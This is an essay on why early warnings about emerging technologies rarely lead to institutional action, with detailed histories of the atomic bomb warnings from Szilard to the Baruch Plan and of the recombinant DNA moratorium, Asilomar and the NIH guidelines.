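# Why early warnings about emerging technologies rarely lead to institutional action

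## What counts as a warning and what counts as action

Scientists and engineers have often warned in public that a new technology could do great harm, and governments have responded very unevenly. In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues warned in a letter to the journal *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, that joining genes from different organisms in the laboratory could be dangerous. Within two years the US government had issued guidelines for such work. In April 2000, Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in a *Wired* magazine cover story that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) could make humans an endangered species, as Dixon (2000) put it in *Manifest Technology*. Joy's essay had far more readers than the biologists' letter but led to no restriction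 on any of the three fields.

The contrast between Joy and the biologists is hard to interpret without clear definitions. They differed in what they wanted, whom they asked and how far off the danger was, and any of these might explain the difference in outcome.

### Warning, request and addressee

In the cases that follow, a warning is a public or official statement by named people that a technology could cause serious harm, made before that harm occurs on a large scale. Official statements include confidential memoranda to governments, because wartime secrecy kept physicists' warnings about the atomic bomb out of print. This definition excludes inquiries that follow a disaster.

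A strange measurement or a worrying trend becomes a warning only when somebody tells others what it means. Meyer and Otto (2016), in *How to warn*, made the same distinction in the study of war and mass atrocity. They argued that scholars blame inaction too much on a lack of political will and treat the warning itself as unproblematic. Christoph Meyer's research group examined conflicts from Rwanda in 1994 to Crimea in 2014, and Meyer (2020), in *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics*, reported that writers tend to overestimate how many real warnings officials received. Many of the messages were vague or hedged. A cautious aside can look like a clear alarm after the event, so it is worth checking what each person wrote at the time.

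A warning can also contain a request, the specific thing it asks someone to do, and an addressee, the person or body with the power to grant it. The 1974 letter had both. Its signatories asked fellow scientists for a moratorium, an agreed temporary halt to a kind of research or deployment, on two classes of experiment. They also asked the director of the US National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of the work, to consider an advisory committee that would draft guidelines. Joy wanted relinquishment, his term for giving up the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge and technology. A critic objected in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* that this was a demand on "everyone in the world", which in effect meant that it had no addressee.

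Intelligence scholars also insist that a warning needs an addressee. *The Warning Renaissance* (Proctor, 2024), which draws on a literature review and consultations with practitioners, concludes that no warning has taken place until someone has explicitly told a decision-maker with the authority or capability to act. Meyer's work similarly supports including a request, because he found that officials respond better to warnings that come with something they can do today. His example is the Imperial College model, which gave British ministers projections of the COVID-19 death rate under each policy they were considering. But a warner who proposes something politically unthinkable loses credibility, and British officials at first considered a lockdown unthinkable. They changed their minds within weeks, so a request that seems hopeless at first may later become acceptable.

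### Institutional action and the outcome scale

Institutional action means a rule, a standing body, a funding condition or a treaty that constrains the technology or its use. Debate, hearings and studies do not count on their own. This test is stricter than Proctor's for intelligence officers, who succeed if their warning brings a decision-maker to a distinct decision point, whatever the decision. Proctor chose that test because intelligence officers are supposed to stay neutral about policy. Scientists who warn about a technology have no such duty and usually want something done. Proctor's test is still useful for sorting failures because it separates officials who considered a request and refused it from those who never looked at it. Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019), in *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts*, make a related distinction among warnings that are ignored, disbelieved, or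 accepted but not acted on.

Outcomes fall on a scale of five steps:

1. Discussion only. People read and argue about the warning, and legislators may hold hearings, but nobody with authority commits money or changes a rule.
2. Funded study. A government or another funder pays for research into the risk. Particle physics offers an example from outside the eight cases. A few experts suggested that collisions in new accelerators at Brookhaven, on Long Island, and at CERN, near Geneva, might set off a process that would destroy the Earth. Other experts assessed the risk, and the experiments went ahead, as *UCLA Law Review* readers learned from *Social Control of Technological Risks*.
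3. Voluntary restraint. The people doing the work agree to stop or limit it, with no legal penalty for breaking ranks. The 1974 moratorium belongs here.
4. Standing body. A government or an international organisation sets up a permanent body to oversee the technology. It counts as institutional action only if its decisions limit what people may do.
5. Binding rule. This covers laws, treaties and enforceable conditions on funding. A funding condition binds only those who take the money, which may leave private companies free to carry on.

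A case's grade is the highest step it reached. The first three steps fall short of institutional action. The scale ranks outcomes by legal form, which is easy to establish from records but is an imperfect guide to effect. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, scientists universally observed the 1974 moratorium, and a statute full of exemptions may well hold back less work than the moratorium did.

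The grade also doesn't show whether the action restrained the technology or sped it up, so we have to ask that separately for each case. A government that takes a warning seriously may decide to build a dangerous technology first. Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt warned of a German atomic bomb and helped start the American effort to build one.

A third question is whether the warning caused the action. Rules often follow a dramatic event that did little to produce them. For example, no new American nuclear plant began construction for decades after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. But *Examples of Warning Signs* (AI Impacts, 2023) points out that safety regulation was already tightening, that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission dated from 1975, and that utilities had already cancelled many planned plants. Similarly, the fact that action followed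 a warning is only weak evidence that the warning influenced it. The evidence is stronger if officials cited the warning in their own papers, or if the rule they adopted closely resembles what the warning requested.

### Warnings, trigger events and warning shots

A warning is an argument about harm to come. A trigger event is a publicised event that makes a risk vivid and opens the way to policy. A warning shot is a harmful event, short of the worst case, that raises concern about worse to come. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collected several overlapping terms and noted that people use them inconsistently. One definition in the collection reserves "warning shot" for a global catastrophe that lowers the risk of human extinction by frightening people. This definition is too narrow for the history of most technologies, where smaller events changed policy.

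Some trigger events harm nobody. In 1997 Scottish researchers announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Dolly had little to do with genetically modified crops, but AI Impacts lists the announcement among the events that fed European hostility to them. Opposition rose by double digits in many European countries between 1996 and 1999, and national bans grew into a de facto moratorium across the European Union. Chernobyl was both a trigger event and a warning shot. The 1986 reactor explosion in Soviet Ukraine killed about 30 people within three months and spread contamination across Europe. Two international treaties on nuclear accidents followed, and Italy closed all its nuclear plants after a referendum. AI Impacts is less confident in the examples it did not study in depth, and the link from a cloned sheep to crop policy deserves doubt. But if the examples are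 even roughly right, the size of a policy response does not depend only on the damage done.

It is important to distinguish warnings from events because both can precede the same action. If a scientist publishes a warning, an accident follows ten years later, and a law passes the year after that, the accident alone may have led to the law. Or the scientist's warning may have helped by explaining what the accident meant.

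### Kingdon's three streams

The American political scientist John Kingdon offered a model for thinking about such combinations in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He based it on US federal health care and transport policy, to explain why governments take up some issues and not others. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) summarises the model as three streams that flow through government at the same time and mostly independently. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something government should deal with. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals, and those that survive tend to be technically sound and easy to carry out. The politics stream consists of elections, changes in public mood and pressure from interest groups.

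Kingdon used the term "policy window" for a short period in which change becomes possible because a recognised problem, a ready solution and political will coincide. A crisis can open a window, and so can a policy entrepreneur, a person who promotes a favoured proposal by attaching it to whatever problem has people's attention.

On this account, a warning contributes only to the problem stream unless it includes a well-made request, which also contributes to the policy stream. Cairney (2017) argued in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* that it is too late to produce a new solution once attention has turned to the problem. Attention moves on before the solution is drafted. If that is right, an unsuccessful warning may still lead to action years later, provided that someone has kept a usable proposal ready for the next trigger event.

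Kingdon's model has known weaknesses. It was made to explain how issues reach the agenda, but many that do never become policy. Signé reports that later scholars therefore split the window into an agenda window, which yields a proposal, and a decision window, in which vetoes and party numbers determine whether the proposal becomes policy. Thomas Birkland found in 1998 that dramatic events do not open windows automatically. Much depends on whether the causes are clear and whether organised groups are ready to use the moment.

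A more awkward complaint is that the model is too flexible. Once a law has passed, a determined reader can nearly always find a problem, a solution and a favourable mood in the years before it. Cairney thinks most scholars apply the model superficially. The remedy is to look for a written proposal that predates the window, and to look just as hard for one in cases where no law followed.

### Collingridge's dilemma

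Kingdon's model applies to any public issue, but new technologies have a difficulty of their own, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted by Evgeny Morozov in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). Early on, few people use a technology and its effects have not yet appeared, so a regulator could easily alter its course but has no clear reason to. By the time the harm is plain, firms have built factories, customers have changed their habits, and both have an interest in carrying on.

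An early warning is an attempt to get round this by giving the reason for change while change is still easy, but the evidence at that stage is weak. Berg and colleagues conceded in 1974 that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and almost anyone who warns early has to concede the same.

Collingridge offered remedies for his dilemma, but Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that people constantly cite the dilemma and neglect the remedies. He advised societies to prefer decisions they can correct, which means keeping several technical options open, favouring low fixed costs, and being wary of projects with long lead times, huge units and specialised infrastructure. A moratorium fits this advice well because the people who agreed to it can lift it, but relinquishment fits it badly.

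The dilemma is also weaker in practice than its wording suggests. Collingridge drew mainly on nuclear power, pollution and the car, but *Social Control of Technological Risks* points to the many technological risks that rich democracies have since brought under control. It argues that knowledge and control vary separately. Risks that arise in scientific research are very poorly understood, but control over them is strong because public funders can attach conditions and the researchers form a small, closely connected community. Newly discovered mechanisms of harm are harder to manage because the science is still in dispute and the activity has often already become an industry. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and spray-can gases that destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, are a standard example. Broad, loosely defined fields such as nanotechnology and AI are difficult because one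 name covers many activities, so a rule based on the name will cover too much or too little.

Recombinant DNA should therefore have been fairly easy to regulate, while CFCs, nanotechnology and AI should have been hard. CFCs fit this scheme less neatly, since governments signed a treaty to limit them in 1987. The easy cases may also make regulators look more capable than they were. Where knowledge is as poor as it was for the first gene-splicing experiments, a safe outcome could reflect good management or luck, a possibility the article itself raises.

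### How the eight cases were chosen

The cases are the atomic bomb; recombinant DNA; CFCs; nuclear winter; nanotechnology; essays on machine intelligence from 1951 to 2014; warnings and rules on AI since 2015; and a pair from biology, mirror life and gain-of-function research. Nuclear winter is the theory that smoke from burning cities would chill the planet. Mirror life refers to hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, and gain-of-function research gives viruses new abilities, such as easier spread. The cases were chosen because they are famous and well documented, and because their outcomes vary.

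A sample picked this way cannot show how often warnings lead to action. The most obvious problem is that deliberately collecting both successes and failures fixes their proportion in advance. Choosing famous cases introduces a subtler bias, because people remember the warnings that came true or changed the law and forget the many about dangers that never arrived. Requiring good records favours countries with open archives. The cases are also not independent, since later warners knew about earlier ones. Joy, for example, compared his own essay to Einstein's letter.

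Measuring how often warnings lead to action would require a list of every warning made over some period, compiled without regard to what happened next. The rate is unlikely to be high. Meyer observes that officials hear warnings from all sides, usually with a request for money attached, and Proctor holds that there will always be more threats than capacity to assess and answer them. Even a very well-run government would not respond to most warnings with a rule or a new agency, and in many cases it would be right not to.

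Eight detailed histories are better suited to testing general claims, since a single counterexample can refute one. The claim that governments act only after a disaster is false if even one government acted on a warning before any accident. One precise request to the right institution that led to no action is enough to show that precision does not guarantee a response.

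## The atomic bomb, 1934–1946

Physicists warned about the atomic bomb repeatedly between 1934 and 1946, but their requests changed. Before the United States entered the Second World War, they asked for secrecy and research money, mainly so that Nazi Germany would not get the weapon first. From 1944 they asked governments to give up some of the advantage the bomb would bring. Governments funded the research, though slowly, and rejected almost every request for restraint.

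### Szilard's patent and the secrecy campaign

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany for England, realised in 1933 that a nuclear reaction might sustain itself. If a neutron striking an atom's nucleus released two more neutrons, each could strike another nucleus, and the reactions would multiply. He patented this chain reaction in 1934 and asked the British government to keep the patent secret. The War Office refused, according to AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks*, but the Admiralty agreed in February 1936. Szilard had told the Admiralty that the process could lead to bombs "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs".

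The Admiralty did nothing more, with good reason. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Katja Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that Szilard wanted the patent to attract official interest and funding, but that he was describing a reaction nobody had observed. He planned to start his search with the wrong elements. In his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled that he eventually gave up on the idea after some experiments on indium and suggested that the Admiralty withdraw the patent.

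Szilard had also tried to organise his colleagues. *Scientists with a secret*, by the historian Spencer Weart, describes a 1935 letter in which he proposed that laboratories in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. He expected people to think this premature "until it will be too late to take any action", the dilemma Collingridge described 45 years later. Britain's leading physicists thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time.

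Fission, in which a uranium nucleus splits when a neutron hits it, was discovered in December 1938. By March 1939, teams at Columbia University in New York and in Paris had found that the split releases more neutrons. Whether a chain reaction was possible now depended on how many neutrons were released. Szilard and several fellow refugees asked laboratories outside the dictatorships to keep sending their papers to journals, which would establish who was first, but to delay printing.

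Szilard's plan for secrecy nearly worked. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia, had answered his first suggestion of it with "Nuts!", but agreed to follow the majority. The *Physical Review* held back the Columbia papers, and prominent British physicists promised their support. Frédéric Joliot, who led the Paris team, refused. Szilard had written to him in February that a cable might follow, and when none came for weeks, the French assumed he had abandoned the idea. As far as they knew, the eventual request came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Joliot's team also doubted that everyone would keep a pact, feared losing credit and funding, and had seen American press reports suggesting that the secret was already out. On 22 April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. Physicists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments,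 and official research programmes followed.

A second attempt at secrecy, in 1940, went better. Szilard withheld his own paper on reactor design and persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back one that pointed the way to plutonium. Columbia also kept secret a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and so was suitable for slowing them in a reactor. German physicists later got this measurement wrong and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, which they never had enough of. In June the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of scientists before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, with no government involvement.

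This was voluntary restraint on the outcome scale, and the war did much to bring it about. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, before Germany overran France.

### The letter to Roosevelt

In a letter to President Roosevelt dated 2 August 1939, Einstein made modest requests, asking for research that might lead to an atomic bomb but not outright for the bomb itself. He suggested, in the text reproduced in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*, that the president appoint a trusted person to keep in touch with the physicists, help secure uranium ore, and find money for experiments that university budgets could not cover. He warned that a single bomb carried by boat might destroy a whole port, and noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized.

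Alexander Sachs, an economist close to the president, delivered Einstein's letter on 11 October 1939. Eight days later, Roosevelt (1939) replied in *President Roosevelt’s response to Dr. Einstein* that he had convened a board to investigate. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the board's initial funding was $6,000, and a full industrial effort began two years later, the day before the attack on Pearl Harbor.

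Even this chronology may give Einstein's letter too much credit. Wellerstein told Grace that the board paid for experiments on whether a bomb or reactor was feasible, and that by about 1941 the Americans thought a bomb was probably too difficult to justify the effort. A British committee concluded the opposite that year and sent the Americans a report, but the American chairman did not pass it on. A British envoy then persuaded Vannevar Bush, a senior administrator of wartime science, that a bomb was worth pursuing. Bush took control of fission research and pushed it into production by late 1942. Wellerstein doubts that the bomb would have come any later without the letter. He says his interpretation is stronger than most but would not be very controversial among serious historians.

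The letter therefore rates only as "funded study" here, though it got roughly what it asked for. Roosevelt could approve the request on his own, since it cost almost nothing, promised his country an advantage and didn't require any rival to agree. The warning about the bomb also encouraged people to build one, just as warnings about AI later led people to found AI companies. Einstein came to regret the letter, saying that had he known Germany would fail to build a bomb, he "would have never lifted a finger".

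### What Grace concluded about acting early

Grace interviewed Wellerstein for a 72-page case study of Szilard, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit working on AI risk, published in 2015. She wanted to check the common story that Szilard foresaw a disruptive technology years ahead and reduced its danger. The case appealed to AI researchers because it resembles AI risk in several ways. AI Impacts lists a novel risk, little concern among leading scientists, a complicated prediction, a narrowly useful remedy, few chances to learn from feedback, and action that begins at least fifteen years before the predicted event. The bomb came only eleven years after Szilard's patent. It is unclear how soon he expected it, but AI Impacts thinks he may well have expected it to take fifteen years or more.

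MIRI's *New report* (2015) lists mixed findings. Szilard made several correct and important predictions. His patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military. His later secrecy efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but this may not have mattered much, because Germany fell far behind for unrelated reasons. The letter alerted Roosevelt, but the committee it led to does not appear to have caused the later acceleration.

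The case gives limited support for acting early on a novel risk. Almost nothing Szilard did before 1939 had a direct effect. His early work mainly prepared him. He had been thinking about chain reactions for five years by the time fission was announced, so he could see at once what it might mean. Wellerstein considers the secrecy campaign Szilard's most important contribution, because the habit of reviewing papers for security grew into the secrecy system of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. Szilard had not planned that system and did not welcome all of it.

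### Bohr and the Franck Report

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and learned about the bomb project in England. He expected an arms race after the war and wanted the United States to tell its Soviet ally about the project, then open talks on international control before anyone used the weapon. In a July 1944 memorandum, later quoted in *Bohr Letter to UN* (Bohr, 1950), he warned that without an agreement "any temporary advantage, however great, may be outweighed by a perpetual menace".

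Bohr met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). Roosevelt seemed sympathetic, but Churchill angrily rejected Bohr's proposal, according to the CERN Courier. The two leaders settled the matter in September at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home. Their note, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), opens by refusing the proposal and ends by ordering enquiries to ensure that Bohr leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". Bush discussed the matter with General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, and reported in his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* of 23 September 1944 that neither of them saw much danger of Bohr being indiscreet. In a memorandum of 25 September, Bush complained that Roosevelt had negotiated with Churchill without consulting the Americans who had studied the question.

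Einstein and Bohr were both world-famous physicists whose warnings reached Roosevelt, and Bohr made his case in person, so access cannot explain why Einstein did better. Bohr was asking Roosevelt to share a secret with a rival, against the wishes of his closest ally, when the project was already far advanced. Bohr's 1944 memorandum also lacked specifics on inspections and on what would happen to existing weapons. More detail might have helped with officials, but it would hardly have persuaded Churchill, who objected to telling anyone at all.

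Scientists inside the project made the next request. On 11 June 1945, a seven-member committee at its Chicago laboratory, including Szilard, completed a report for the Secretary of War. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for international control and start an arms race. They proposed demonstrating the bomb on a desert or barren island before representatives of the United Nations, as the wartime allies called themselves. They suggested that control could then work by either rationing uranium ore or tracking every pound mined. They thought other countries would need three or four years to overcome America's head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

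This forecast was excellent, but the report came too late. The Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017) notes that the Interim Committee, which advised the government on the bomb, had already concluded on 1 June that the United States should use it as soon as possible and without warning. The scientists formed their group after hearing this. Their advice was also hard to follow. They favored a demonstration if international control looked achievable. If it did not, they thought the government should delay even a demonstration to protect its lead, unless research funding would run out in the meantime. Officials read the report closely enough to ink out some of its sentences, but the United States still dropped the bomb on Hiroshima eight weeks after the report was written.

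### The Acheson–Lilienthal report and the Baruch Plan

The bombing of Hiroshima was the trigger event that earlier warnings had lacked. Within months, governments began serious diplomacy on international control, which Roosevelt and Churchill had dismissed in one sentence. In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to study it. The US State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson for a policy, and a board of consultants under David Lilienthal wrote one. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb, supplied most of the physics.

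The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946 said that a ban backed by inspections would not be enough. It proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium mines and run every activity that could lead to a weapon. Countries could still operate power plants, using fuel that the report wrongly said could be made useless for bombs. The authority would spread its facilities among nations so that no country would gain a decisive advantage if the system collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs and plants in stages.

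President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present a plan to the UN commission. Baruch kept the proposed international authority but gave mining and refining back to private industry. He added a survey of Soviet resources as a first step. Violators would be punished swiftly, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order five days later. Countries would first outlaw atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, then set up controls subject to the veto.

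Neither side changed its position. In the final vote in December 1946, ten members of the commission supported Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not go forward because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. In 1957, governments founded a much weaker version of the proposed authority, the International Atomic Energy Agency. Summerscales (2026) explains in *The Race to Nonproliferation* that the agency oversees nuclear activity but does not own the materials, whereas the 1946 plan intended the authority to own them.

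### What the Atomic Energy Act created

The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed in August 1946, set binding rules, but only for the United States. It created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission to take over the army's bomb plants and laboratories, gave the federal government ownership of fissionable material, and imposed criminal penalties for revealing restricted atomic information.

Scientists had lobbied hard for civilian control and can claim some credit for it. But the Act constrained private companies and researchers, while the commission it created went on making bombs. The stockpile grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949. The campaign also diverted scientists from the question of international control. Zaidi and Dafoe cite the historian Barton Bernstein's judgement that American scientists put far more effort into the domestic fight in 1946 than into analysing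 their country's plans for international control. The two debates became linked, and Republicans who sided with the military on domestic control tended to do so on international control.

### Did international control ever have a chance?

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed secrets that Moscow considered vital to its security. Any staged process favoured one side, since only one had bombs. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years and saw little reason to trade it away. Stalin had ordered a crash bomb programme in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on his papers, shows that in November 1946 he approved a proposal for international inspection, but cautions that this does not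 mean he wanted an agreement. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

Others put more weight on American decisions. Chace (1996), in *Sharing the Atom Bomb*, suggests that the Cold War might not have happened if Acheson had succeeded. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained at the time that the Soviets had only two cards, their uranium reserves and the state of their research, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to play. Oppenheimer also blamed Soviet non-cooperation, but thought Washington should have approached Moscow directly at the highest level instead of through the United Nations. Truman soon regretted appointing Baruch.

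These criticisms show that the United States made a poor offer, but not that Stalin would have accepted a better one. Soviet evidence strongly suggests that he would not have done so by mid-1946, and dropping Baruch's changes would probably have altered only who took the blame. A lost opportunity is more plausible in 1944, when the two countries were still allies and Stalin had not yet begun his crash programme. Soviet spies were already reporting on the project, so Bohr's proposal would have given away less than Churchill feared, but it might also have earned little gratitude. An agreement was unlikely even then, but Roosevelt and Churchill rejected the proposal without finding out whether Stalin would agree.

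## Recombinant DNA, 1973–1982

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. They usually put it into a bacterium, which copies the foreign genes every time it divides. In the early 1970s the usual host was *Escherichia coli*, or *E. coli*, a species that lives in the human gut. Biologists feared that a laboratory strain carrying genes from a tumour virus or genes for antibiotic resistance might infect people or pass the new genes to other bacteria.

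Nobody had seen the harm the biologists warned of, and the feared epidemics never came. Yet just over seven months after publishing their warning, they had a binding rule based on their proposals. They mainly needed agreement among themselves and from the agency that funded them, whereas Bohr had needed Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin to agree.

### From a phone call to a moratorium

In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, told a summer course on Long Island that she planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Her teacher there, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Berg recalls in Distillations' *Science, Interrupted* (2025) that he was surprised at first and, after thinking about it a little, found the call outrageous. But after consulting colleagues, he could not convince himself that the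 experiment was free of risk. He called it off because he decided he had no right to take that risk on behalf of the people working around him.

Few of the people doing recombinant DNA research knew much about handling germs. Most had trained in biochemistry or molecular biology (Peterson, 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*), so the early objections came from colleagues who worked with viruses and bacteria.

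Wider alarm began when the technique became easy. In June 1973, at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampshire, Herbert Boyer described an enzyme that cut DNA so that pieces from different sources would stick together. He and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had used it to join two plasmids, small loops of bacterial DNA that each carried resistance to a different antibiotic. Someone in the audience called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts that two researchers asked for a discussion of the hazards, and that the next morning those still present took about half an hour to vote for a letter to the National Academy of Sciences. In the letter, the conference chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, warned that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public, and asked the Academy to set up a committee. *Science*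 printed the letter in September.

The Academy asked Berg to lead the committee, and he met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974. The danger no longer seemed remote. Time's *DOOMSDAY* reported that scientists were writing to Stanford for plasmids and that some planned the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up. Norton Zinder, one of the six, said that if the group "had any guts at all" it would tell people not to do these experiments.

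In the letter that followed in July, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg and ten co-signatories asked scientists everywhere to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

- Type 1 covered new plasmids that might give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, where the strain did not already have it. It also covered new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics, unless plasmids with those combinations already existed in nature.
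- Type 2 covered joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself, such as a plasmid or the DNA of another virus.

For a third kind of work, joining animal DNA to bacterial plasmids, the group asked colleagues only to weigh their plans carefully. The pause was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading. To that end, the group asked for an international meeting early the next year.

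Some colleagues resented the letter. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in gut bacteria, wrote to *Nature* that he wished the Americans had put their case "less pompously". A word dropped from the journal's version of the letter had made it look as if they wanted to ban his long-standing research. But Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama stopped his own Type 1 experiments and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter restrictions. On 7 October 1974, less than eleven weeks after the letter appeared, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) set up the advisory committee that the signatories had requested.

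### The Asilomar conference

The international meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 150 people came, some 60 of them from 12 countries outside the United States. Berg chose the final list. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened by telling the audience that if they could not reach a consensus, there was nobody else to turn to.

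For three days it looked as if the scientists might not agree. A working group on plasmids presented a long and cautious set of rules, and James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, called for an end to the moratorium without such restrictions. Watson had signed the 1974 letter, and Singer asked him what had changed in six months. A group on animal viruses thought that existing precautions for tumour viruses were enough for most experiments. One of its members, Andrew Lewis, dissented in writing and wanted to wait for safer vectors, the plasmids or viruses that carry foreign DNA into a cell.

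Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, promoted "biological containment," the idea that did most to break the deadlock. Researchers could design bacteria and plasmids that would die outside the laboratory, so that an escape would matter less. This reduced their dependence on high-security rooms, which were scarce and expensive. A group of scientists who worked on viruses that infect bacteria drafted a safer design that night.

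On the third evening, a panel of lawyers told the scientists that the public would insist on having a say. One of the lawyers, Roger Dworkin, explained how an injured worker might sue the scientists and suggested that the US secretary of labor might end up setting their rules. Fredrickson thinks this frightened the scientists into uniting. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and the next day the participants approved it on a show of hands, with four or five against, including Watson and Cohen, who had both signed the 1974 letter.

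The day after the conference ended, the new NIH committee held its first meeting and adopted the conference statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. On the outcome scale, this is a binding rule, imposed as a funding condition and overseen by a standing body. The warning clearly caused it, because the government had set up the committee at the signatories' request and the committee took its first rules from their conference.

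### How the guidelines worked

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) based its rules on the principle that the strength of containment should match the estimated risk of the experiment. Because early estimates would be little better than guesses, it recommended starting with strict precautions and adjusting them as evidence came in.

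The NIH took another sixteen months to turn the Asilomar recommendations into full guidelines, which it issued on 23 June 1976. The guidelines were stricter than the recommendations they replaced, according to the Federal Register notice *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. They gave each permitted experiment two grades, one for the laboratory (P) and one for the host organism (EK, after the K-12 strain of *E. coli*).

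| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard good practice for handling microbes |
| P2 | A few extra precautions, such as not creating airborne droplets |
| P3 | A laboratory at lower air pressure than the rest of the building, so that air leaks inwards |
| P4 | Airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving, as for the most dangerous known germs |
| EK1 | Ordinary K-12, which is unlikely to settle in the human gut |
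| EK2 | Weakened K-12, of which about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory |
| EK3 | An EK2 system whose safety researchers had confirmed in animals |

Physical and biological containment backed each other up. The room might still hold a weakened bacterium that proved hardier than expected, and one carried out on someone's sleeve would probably die. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) reported that by January 1977 the NIH had certified a few EK2 systems but nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval.

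The Asilomar statement matched precautions to the type of experiment. If two kinds of bacteria already swapped genes in nature, researchers could combine their DNA with minimal precautions. For DNA from frogs or other cold-blooded animals, the statement recommended a low-risk laboratory and the safest available host. For DNA from mammals and birds, it recommended a moderate-risk laboratory and a host shown to grow poorly outside the laboratory, because such DNA was more likely to carry viruses that could infect people.

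The NIH also banned some experiments for the time being. Researchers could not use DNA from the more dangerous germs, clone genes for powerful poisons such as botulinum toxin, or release engineered organisms into the environment. They needed special permission to grow more than ten litres of culture containing recombinant DNA known to make a harmful product.

The NIH enforced its guidelines through funding. They applied to its own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors from the day it issued them (NIH, 1976). Other federal agencies then agreed to require the same of the researchers they funded. An agency could withhold support from anyone who broke the rules, a method the government used again for later rules on pathogen research. The NIH could not enforce the guidelines on private companies, but Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, reported that most had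 decided to comply voluntarily.

### The fights in Cambridge and Congress

The scientists had hoped to settle the matter among themselves, but publicity about the hazards alarmed other people. When Harvard University wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, Mayor Alfred Vellucci called a public hearing, which the city council held the day the NIH issued its guidelines. The council then halted P3 and P4 experiments in the city and asked a board of local residents to study the question. After hearing evidence for months, the board recommended allowing the work with some added safeguards, and the council passed an ordinance to that effect in February 1977.

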